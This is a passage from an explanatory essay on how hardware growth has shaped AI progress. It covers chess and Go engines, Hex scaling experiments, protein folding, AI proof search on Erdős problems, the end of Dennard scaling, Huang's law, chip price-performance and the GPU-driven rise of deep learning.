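In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics but argued that Elo was still the natural scale for chess skill, since chess organisations had chosen it long before the debate about AI and use it to divide players into classes 200 points wide. When a reader replied that any numerical scale is arbitrary, he agreed that this was arguably true.

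Where people fall on the scale matters more than which scale is used. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021. That 665-point gap gives Stockfish odds of about 46 to 1, so Carlsen could expect to score roughly two points in 100 games. Ratings from computer-only lists do not match human ratings exactly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Programs gained Elo steadily through the whole human range and well beyond it.

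Chess ratings have a limit, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600, and he expected ratings to level off within a few years. He reasoned that a player who makes no mistakes in half of its games will at least draw those games against a perfect opponent. It therefore scores at least 25%, which puts it at most about 200 points below perfect play. Stockfish's 2021 rating is close to where the old trend of 50 points a year would have taken it from Felten's figure of 3400, but ratings from different lists are too hard to compare to show whether his forecast was right.

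### Learned judgement in Go

Go is much harder to search than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also harder to judge. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn them. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

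AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, took less than 20 years. It used one neural network to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each legal move, and searched mainly the most likely ones. A second network estimated who would win from the position alone, so the search did not have to follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo combined this estimate with the results of quick simulated games.

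In each cycle, the search followed moves that looked likely or had already produced good results until it reached a new position. It then evaluated that position and used the result to update its estimate for every move that led there. After many cycles, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

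McCarthy had been certain that a successful Go program would need to be able to break a position into parts, but AlphaGo had no separate component for this. Hardware still mattered despite AlphaGo's better judgement. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, assuming for simplicity that it had about 75 times as many processors and that each was about 100 times better.

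A successor, AlphaZero, used learned judgement to play chess. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. One of Felten's readers complained that the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, which had to play without its library of openings and spend exactly a minute on every move. Even so, AlphaZero played at least as well as Stockfish while examining almost 900 times fewer positions.

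### Trading training for search

AlphaZero needed less search because its training had already used a great deal of compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training compute, which developers use once, is needed to replace a given amount of inference compute, which the program uses on every move. He used Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex suits the purpose because its board size is easy to change and an existing program could play perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

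Jones trained about 200 neural networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, and this trade-off continued until the network needed no look-ahead at all. He had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. A developer whose program will play millions of games can therefore save a lot of compute overall by training it for longer.

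In Hex, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points across the range between the weakest and the best possible play. A network with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that a player with twice as many draws also wins two-thirds of the time in a very simple game, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Perhaps a Hex player with more compute has more strategies to choose from, but Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

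His results also bear on step 3 of the hardware argument, that faster machines solve only slightly larger problems. Each increase in the width of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, which would take between five and six years at the pace of Moore's Law. The compute needed for brute force would grow far faster. Going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, and since each can be empty or hold either player's piece, the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of about 129 million. With learning, the compute needed still grew exponentially, but by a much smaller factor. The experiment covered only small boards and one game with simple rules, and Jones was not sure the pattern would hold elsewhere.

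### Weather and proteins

Logarithmic returns also appear outside games. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much compute reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much calculation, which is polynomial growth. Performance that improves linearly with the logarithm of compute is therefore not enough to show that a problem takes exponential time.

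Protein folding looks more like chess. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a moderately sized one has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, according to an early estimate. Biologists score a predicted shape from 0 to 100 by how well it matches the real one. Thompson and colleagues report a gain of 6.7 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but this figure does not show what compute achieved before neural networks transformed the field. They found usable data for only five systems in about 200 papers, and two of the five were versions of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that drove much of the transformation.

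An experiment with Rosetta@home, a project that runs an older prediction method on volunteers' computers, gives better evidence. The researchers kept the method the same but generated more candidate shapes. For the hardest proteins, Thompson and colleagues report an improvement of 3% per tenfold increase in compute in their text, but the figures in their table work out to only 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. The method started at about 32 points on these proteins. Even at three points per tenfold increase, gaining another 50 points would take nearly 17 such increases, which no foreseeable hardware could supply.

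AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes experimenters had already measured, so it did not have to search through the possible shapes. It compared each new protein with related ones from other species, because units that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. In 2020 its second version predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold also used far more compute than most earlier systems, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger machines. But the Rosetta experiment suggests that larger machines would have achieved little with the old method.

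### Searching for proofs

Possible proofs also form a tree. Each step applies a rule or an earlier theorem to what the mathematician has established so far. If there are 100 reasonable choices at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible arguments of 20 steps. Lighthill thought this explosion had cancelled out the benefits of faster machines. Language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, can narrow the search by proposing steps that resemble successful mathematics, much as AlphaGo's first network narrowed the search in Go.

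AI models have improved very quickly on maths problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in an early test. Counting the problems solved in either of two runs raised the total to eight. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% (97.6% before rounding) on a corrected version of the set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, so the score is not entirely independent evidence.

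*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test because it uses problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

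GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Because of a pricing error, Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each, so they did not fail because of a budget below $300. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. The table shows every success, including those from the original test.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
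|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, the attempts cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the original test, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. The successful attempts cost less than $5,000. Most of the rest went to failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra did not solve. Koch and colleagues similarly found that 12 times as much computation let old mixed-integer programming solvers finish very few more problems. Adamczewski and Bloom nevertheless conclude that spending more leads to more solutions, since three of the five problems took more than $300 to solve. They have not yet systematically measured how the number of solutions grows with the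 budget.

Problem 1 shows why a faster search through examples would not be enough. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a set of n numbers. Mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Checking sets one by one could not refute him, because his claim covers sets of every size. Astra used linear algebra to construct an endless series of sets in which the largest number eventually falls below any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ.

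The test probably underestimates the models' mathematical ability, because they have to write out their arguments in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive an advanced result that the 18-page proof could cite.

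OpenAI's own figures make discoveries look much cheaper. The company estimated that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 of computation, as quoted in the thezvi blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried and failed to solve, and Epoch's results show that failures can account for nearly all of the cost. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed, and that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem.

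By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, counting solutions by humans or machines. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published in a single release that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from a larger search without knowing how much computation OpenAI used or how many problems it attempted.

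## How fast chips improve

Premise 2 of the hardware argument is that hardware of a given size improves no faster than some fixed power of the time elapsed. Chips have improved much faster than that for about sixty years. But the premise is close to the true claim that a chip's output grows as a fixed power of how far its makers have shrunk its parts.

### Shrinking a transistor

Transistors are electrical switches, and a chip calculates by turning billions of them on and off. If engineers make every transistor narrower and shorter by a factor of k, the same area of chip holds k² times as many. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM pointed out that smaller transistors would also be faster and use less energy. The smallest features on IBM's memory chips then measured 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, and Dennard's group projected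 shrinking them to fractions of a micron.

The rule that engineers now call Dennard scaling is to lower a transistor's voltage by the same factor k as its dimensions. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, then also falls by a factor of k. The energy needed to switch the transistor is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of k³. The transistor also switches k times faster, so a chip with k² as many transistors does k³ times as much work per second. Because each switch takes k³ times less energy, the chip draws the same power as before. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame derive this result, and the National Academies give 1.4 as the typical value of k for one generation of chips.

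With k = 1.4, one generation of shrinking puts 1.96 times as many transistors on the same area and makes each one 1.4 times as fast, so output rises by a factor of 2.74 with no increase in power. If a generation takes two years, transistors become 29 times narrower after ten generations, or 20 years. A chip of the same size then holds about 840 times as many transistors and has about 24,000 times the output.

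Output is the cube of the total shrinkage, so it is a polynomial in shrinkage. It grew exponentially with time because each generation divided the width of a transistor by roughly the same factor, about 1.4. After g generations, the total shrinkage is 1.4^g and output has grown by a factor of 2.74^g. Premise 2 would have been right if the shrinkage had grown by a fixed amount each generation, from 1 to 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and so on. Ten generations would then have raised output by a factor of only 125.

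Physics did not guarantee the steady pace. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry never followed Dennard's rules completely. It still got most of their benefits for about 30 years.

Buying more chips has a weaker effect than shrinking them. Doubling the number of chips at most doubles the work they do, and the gain is usually somewhat smaller because the chips have to exchange data. Adding chips therefore makes output grow exponentially only while the number of chips also grows exponentially.

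### What ended in the 2000s

Dennard scaling required ever lower voltages, which leakage eventually prevented. Leakage is the small current that still flows through a transistor when it is switched off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage increases tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction in the voltage needed to turn the transistor on. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power was about 0.01% of switching power in 1-micron chips, but about 10% in 0.1-micron chips. The chip designer Rambus reports a general consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007, when voltages could fall no further.

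If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k. A chip with k² times as many transistors, each switching k times as fast, then draws k² times as much power. That is almost twice as much each generation, and all of it turns into heat. If the power cannot rise, output grows by a factor of only 1.4 each generation instead of 2.74.

This is why clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising. It rose from about 5 million in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, but the magazine Asterisk reports that it has been flat since 2004. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, runs at 1.83 billion steps a second. Chip makers used their extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them.

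Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. From the mid-1940s to 2000, the number of calculations a computer at full speed could do with a given amount of energy doubled about every 1.57 years. This pattern is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. In a 2016 *Electronic Design* article, he and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD put the doubling time since 2000 at about 2.6 years. Efficiency grows about 83-fold in a decade at the old rate and about 14-fold at the new one. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which it dates to "2000 or so". It adds that AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend.

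Laptops did better than this in everyday use because designers learned to power down idle parts, and most computers run at full speed only 1–2% of the time. Powering down idle parts does little for AI chips because their owners try to keep them busy.

AI chips have followed the slower trend or done slightly better. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* puts the gain in energy efficiency at 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) also gives 40%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the same rate but calls it a doubling every 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. Ho and colleagues cite 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's two figures may refer to different kinds of calculation.

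### Whether Moore's Law is dead

How fast chips improve depends on the measure. The number of transistors on a chip was still growing exponentially when Asterisk examined the question shortly after GPT-4's release, but clock speed stopped growing two decades ago. The main dispute is over the cost of a transistor, the subject of Moore's first projection.

Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, says the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre generation of chips and has risen since. If so, newer factories have packed more transistors onto a chip without making them cheaper, and Moore's Law in its original sense ended more than a decade ago. Intel argued during the 2010s that its own cost per transistor was still falling. Manufacturers keep their costs secret, so outsiders cannot easily check these claims, and the trend may differ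 between companies.

Chipmakers' views on whether Moore's Law is over tend to match their commercial interests. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared it dead in 2019, and his company's chips have gained far more from better design than from smaller transistors. Intel built its business on shrinking transistors. According to Rambus, Intel's Mark Bohr remained optimistic about further shrinking, though he accepted that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough.

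The names of chip generations make progress look faster than it is. In the "3-nanometre" generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap that projects this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.26 over about 15 years, less than the industry used to achieve in two years. Asterisk gives two physical reasons to expect shrinking to end around 2030. Heat can randomly flip a switch that is too small, and manufacturers cannot use light to draw features much finer than its wavelength.

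Such forecasts have been wrong before. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power use. Manufacturers then adopted transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, which leak far less. They can also stack transistors to fit more of them on a chip without shrinking them.

In 2026 Epoch AI still lists higher transistor density among the main sources of progress in AI chips. The immediate limits on supply are in manufacturing. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. In late 2025 the scarcest part may have been high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

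### More work from each transistor

AI chips improved much faster than their transistors. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry of the result separately. This work therefore suits chips with thousands of simple arithmetic units running at the same time, and largely avoids the problem of dividing a program among them.

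Designers also shortened the numbers that chips calculate with. A 32-bit number is far more precise than most neural networks need, and chips now offer formats as short as 4 bits. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. It also shrinks the circuit that multiplies them to about a quarter of its size, because simple multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other.

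Another gain came from dedicated matrix hardware. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, estimates that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a simple multiplication and addition. An instruction to multiply whole blocks of numbers has about the same overhead but does much more arithmetic, so Dally estimates the overhead at only 16–22%.

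In 2018 Huang claimed that Nvidia's chips were following a new, faster law. In a speech quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said they had sped up molecular simulations 25 times in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's Law. His figure for Moore's Law assumes a doubling every 18 months; a doubling every two years gives less than six times. Journalists soon named the trend Huang's law.

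Between 2012 and 2024, the top speed of a single Nvidia chip at running neural networks rose about 5,000-fold. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken this increase down by cause, and the factors he gives for each cause multiply to 4,800.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | At most two more halvings, to 2 bits and 1 bit |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 | Little, since the overhead is already 16–22% |
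| Smaller transistors, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | Some, but slowly |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | Some, if networks can tolerate more zeros |
| Two pieces of silicon joined as one chip | 2 | Plenty, but each piece adds to the cost |

The two largest factors together account for a 400-fold gain out of the 4,800-fold total, and neither can happen again on the same scale. The first compares 32-bit arithmetic on the 2012 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the 2024 chip, so a scientist who still needs 32 bits gains nothing from it. Without the shorter numbers and the second piece of silicon, the improvement is 75-fold in 12 years, or a doubling every 1.9 years. Smaller transistors alone gave a doubling only every 7.6 years.

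The most recent step relied even more on gains of this kind. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reports Dally's breakdown from a year earlier, when the H100 was the newest chip and the total gain was 1,000-fold in a decade. Shorter numbers accounted for a factor of 16 and smaller transistors for 2.5, as Dally's Hot Chips slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), also show. Nvidia's next chip, the B200, was five times as fast. Comparing the two breakdowns shows that halving the length of the numbers again gave a factor of two, the second piece of silicon gave another two, and smaller transistors gave only 1.2.

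Critics have called Huang's law an illusion that depends on Moore's Law. They are partly right, because smaller transistors made room for dedicated matrix hardware. Dally credits the new hardware in his breakdown, so the breakdown probably understates what smaller transistors contributed.

Dally expects chips to become another ten times more efficient through better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data. He estimates that efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the previous 12 years. Huang's law describes a period when designers adapted general-purpose hardware to one kind of calculation, and much of that adaptation is now complete.

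### What a dollar buys

Price-performance, the calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, is a better guide to how much compute AI developers can afford. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. This is slightly faster than doubling every two years, which would be 41% a year.

Epoch calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It defines a chip's performance as its speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers therefore shows no improvement, which excludes most of the largest factor in Huang's law from the measure.

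The estimate covers only three years, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives growth of about 40% a year. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. Stanford HAI reports that costs fell by 30% a year, so a dollar bought 43% more each year.

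Long forecasts should probably assume that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 a year. At 32% a year, a dollar buys 16 times as much computing after a decade, and at 49% it buys 54 times as much. But if a problem takes 2ⁿ operations, even the faster rate raises the largest n that a fixed budget can handle by only one every 1.7 years.

Chip prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, largely because Epoch uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's profit margin. More competition could therefore make computing cheaper without technical progress, but only until it eliminated those margins.

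All these figures are top speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower. The figures also leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) likewise notes that its figures exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

### Physical limits

The cost of electricity may eventually limit how cheap computing can get. Erasing a bit of information always releases at least a few billionths of a trillionth of a joule of heat. A reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times that much energy. The chip must also charge the wires between its transistors, which probably takes more energy than the switching, and the charge needed per centimetre of wire has barely changed since 2007.

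Ho and colleagues combined estimates of the smallest practical transistors, wires and voltages to estimate how efficient chips of the present kind can become. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency doubles every two years, chips will reach the central estimate in about 2037, 15 years after the H100's release. If it doubles every 2.7 years, they will reach it in about 2043.

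This ceiling also limits price-performance. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If they also became 200 times more efficient, the same work would still need about $15 of electricity, roughly 1/2,200 of the original total. If a dollar bought 49% more computing each year, the cost would reach that floor in about 19 years, assuming electricity didn't get cheaper.

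Ho and colleagues' ceiling does not cover computers that calculate with light or inside their memory, or reversible computers, which recover most of the energy they use for switching instead of losing it as heat. Any of these could be more efficient, but none is close to replacing ordinary chips. Unless one does, premise 2 will eventually be too optimistic, because even polynomial growth has no ceiling.

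Moving data is already a bigger problem than arithmetic for some AI work. Reading a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as a calculation with it, by Ho and colleagues' figures. Reading is also slow. The B200 can do up to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but read only 8 trillion bytes from memory, so it must do 2,500 operations per byte to stay fully busy. A language model writing a reply for a single user does only one or two, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

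Over 20 years, the speed of arithmetic on chips rose 90,000-fold, while the speed of reading memory rose only 30-fold, according to Asterisk. It calculated that if memory kept to this trend and limited training, the compute used to train a model could grow no more than threefold by 2030. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Training largely avoids the memory limit by using each number it loads on many examples at once.

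Newer hardware has also helped with running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Stacking memory in layers close to the processor makes reading it faster but traps heat. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Memory loses its contents sooner when it is hot, so the chip must refresh it more often, which produces more heat.

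Spreading the parts out would make them easier to cool, but signals would take longer to travel between them. In one step of the H100's clock, light travels only 16 centimetres, and signals in wires are slower. A one-way message between two chips 16 metres apart takes at least 100 steps. A building full of chips therefore cannot work like a single enormous processor, and programmers have to divide the work so that each chip can do a lot before it needs a result from another.

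## What Moore's Law did for deep learning

Neural networks take a lot of computing power because processing each example requires at least one multiplication for every connection between units. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first ones, wrote in 1960 that as the number of connections grows, the burden on an ordinary digital computer "soon becomes excessive". *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) quotes his remark and argues that a lack of computing power held neural networks back from the beginning.

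This burden grows polynomially, unlike that of the exponential problems in the hardware argument. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, doubling the size of both layers quadruples the number of connections. When computing power doubles every two years, engineers can make the layers about 1.4 times as large every two years without spending more, as long as they train on the same number of examples.

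Rosenblatt's networks also could not learn to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs was on, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969. Such a network divides its inputs with a single flat boundary, and no flat boundary can separate these cases from the others. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers of units would solve the problem. According to Thompson and colleagues, researchers abandoned much of this work because computers were too weak, but another reason was that researchers lacked a well-known, efficient way to train the extra layers. In the 1980s several groups discovered that they could do this with backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects the error.

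By one measure that Thompson and colleagues cite, computer hardware improved about 50,000-fold over the following decades, equivalent to about 31 years of Moore's Law. Neural networks grew at a similar rate, so the cost of training one stayed roughly the same. In 2009, researchers still found large networks too slow to train.

### The move to graphics chips

Chip makers developed graphics chips for video games. A game has to calculate the colour of every pixel in every frame, and a chip with hundreds of simple processors can work on many pixels at once. The same design suits neural networks. But until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics chip for anything other than graphics had to rewrite the problem as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia then introduced CUDA, a language similar to C that let them program the chip directly.

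Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a graphics chip with 240 processors to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Recent networks of this kind at the time had fewer than four million weights. The graphics chip could train one with 100 million in about a day instead of several weeks. In tests on single layers, it was 12 to 72 times faster than an ordinary processor, with the largest gains on the largest layers.

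They had to design their program around the new chip. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, the chip spent only 0.5% of the time calculating and the rest moving numbers in and out of its memory. They therefore kept all the weights in the chip's memory throughout training.

A year later, a group in Switzerland tested whether computing power alone could replace better methods. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Other researchers had turned to increasingly complicated methods for this task, but the Swiss group used plain backpropagation on plain networks. They made the networks much larger and trained them on a graphics card, which was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

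Cireşan and colleagues' best network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier method had misread 39. The difference could be luck, but an old, simple method had at least matched the complicated ones. Without the graphics card, training would have taken about six months. They said that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same training would have taken more than ten years then. They concluded that better hardware may matter more than better algorithms, though they expected the best results from combining the two.

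Computing power also let them generate more training data. Before each pass through the 60,000 images, their program rotated, stretched and bent every digit slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credit these distortions with preventing such a large network from merely memorising its examples.

Thompson and colleagues put the speedup from graphics chips at 5 to 15 times initially and more than 35 times by 2012. The first figure understates what the chips could already do in 2009, because in the experiments by Raina and colleagues it applied only to a method called sparse coding, and deep belief networks sped up far more. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a speedup of more than 50 times. Such comparisons depend on how well programmers use the ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues note that special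 instructions could in theory make their ordinary processor up to four times faster.

Researchers got a 35-fold gain, equivalent to about ten years of Moore's Law, within about five years by switching to a different kind of chip. Moore's Law still contributed, because fitting hundreds of processors on a chip required decades of shrinking transistors.

### AlexNet

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition contest. Contestants' programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

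In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most experts had thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. Their network, AlexNet, learned all 60 million of its weights from examples. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image and so can reuse the same weights.

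The training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each card, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. A network with half as many pattern detectors in each convolutional layer, trained on a single card, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. The researchers wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that they expected faster chips and larger datasets to improve their results.

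### The same network in 1997

How long would the same training have taken in the 1990s? AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion FLOP to process an image, and working out the changes to its weights takes roughly twice as much again. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on the full set of images 90 times, so the training compute was about

3 × 1.43 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Over five to six days, that is about a trillion FLOP a second, or 30% of the two cards' combined top speed.

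For comparison, the table assumes that a desktop computer in 1997 cost $2,000 and could sustain 100 million FLOP a second, and that many desktops could share the work without losing any time.

| Hardware | FLOP per second | Training time | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5–6 days | $1,000, plus a computer to hold them |
| One desktop, 1997 | 100 million | about 150 years | $2,000 |
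| 150 desktops, 1997 | 15 billion | about a year | $300,000 |
| 10,000 desktops, 1997 | 1 trillion | 5–6 days | $20 million |

The figures reported by Cireşan and colleagues give a shorter estimate. If a graphics card is 40 times faster than a 2010 processor, and that processor is 20 times faster than one from the 1990s, the card is 800 times faster than the 1990s processor. Training AlexNet on one 1990s processor would then have taken 22 to 26 years. This estimate is probably too low, because AlexNet used newer cards and used them more efficiently, but even 22 years is far too long for a research project.

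ASCI Red, the world's fastest supercomputer in 1997, is a real counterpart to the last row of the table. It combined thousands of Intel processors, cost around $50 million and ran at just over a trillion FLOP a second. It might have trained AlexNet in about a week, if its processors had not lost much time exchanging data. Even in 2010, Cireşan and colleagues considered this delay a serious obstacle to training on clusters.

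A rich laboratory could therefore have afforded to train AlexNet once in the 1990s. Developing it would have been much harder, because researchers find a good design largely by trial and error. Twenty consecutive training runs take less than four months on the two cards, but would have taken about 20 years on the 150 desktops. Cheaper computing mattered so much partly because it let researchers try many designs that failed.

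The table implies that a trillion FLOP a second became roughly 10,000 times cheaper in 15 years. Doubling every two years over that time gives a factor of only about 180. Moore's Law therefore explains only part of the change, and much of the rest came from chips that suited this kind of calculation.

### The case for putting hardware first

The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued since the 1970s that AI mainly lacked computing power. In his 1976 essay "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", he wrote that researchers' computers were far weaker than brains, and that this made easy problems look hard and led people to work on the wrong problems.

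In 1998 Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. A robot vision program needed about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that does this processing. He multiplied the two figures and rounded the result up to 100 trillion instructions a second, which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s.

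Moravec also had an explanation for why decades of better hardware had done so little for AI. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, AI programs usually ran on machines that performed about a million instructions a second. As computers became cheaper, laboratories bought more of them instead of giving each program a faster one. His account fits poorly with the history by Thompson and colleagues, in which neural networks used more compute as hardware improved. Moravec, however, was describing AI programs in general.

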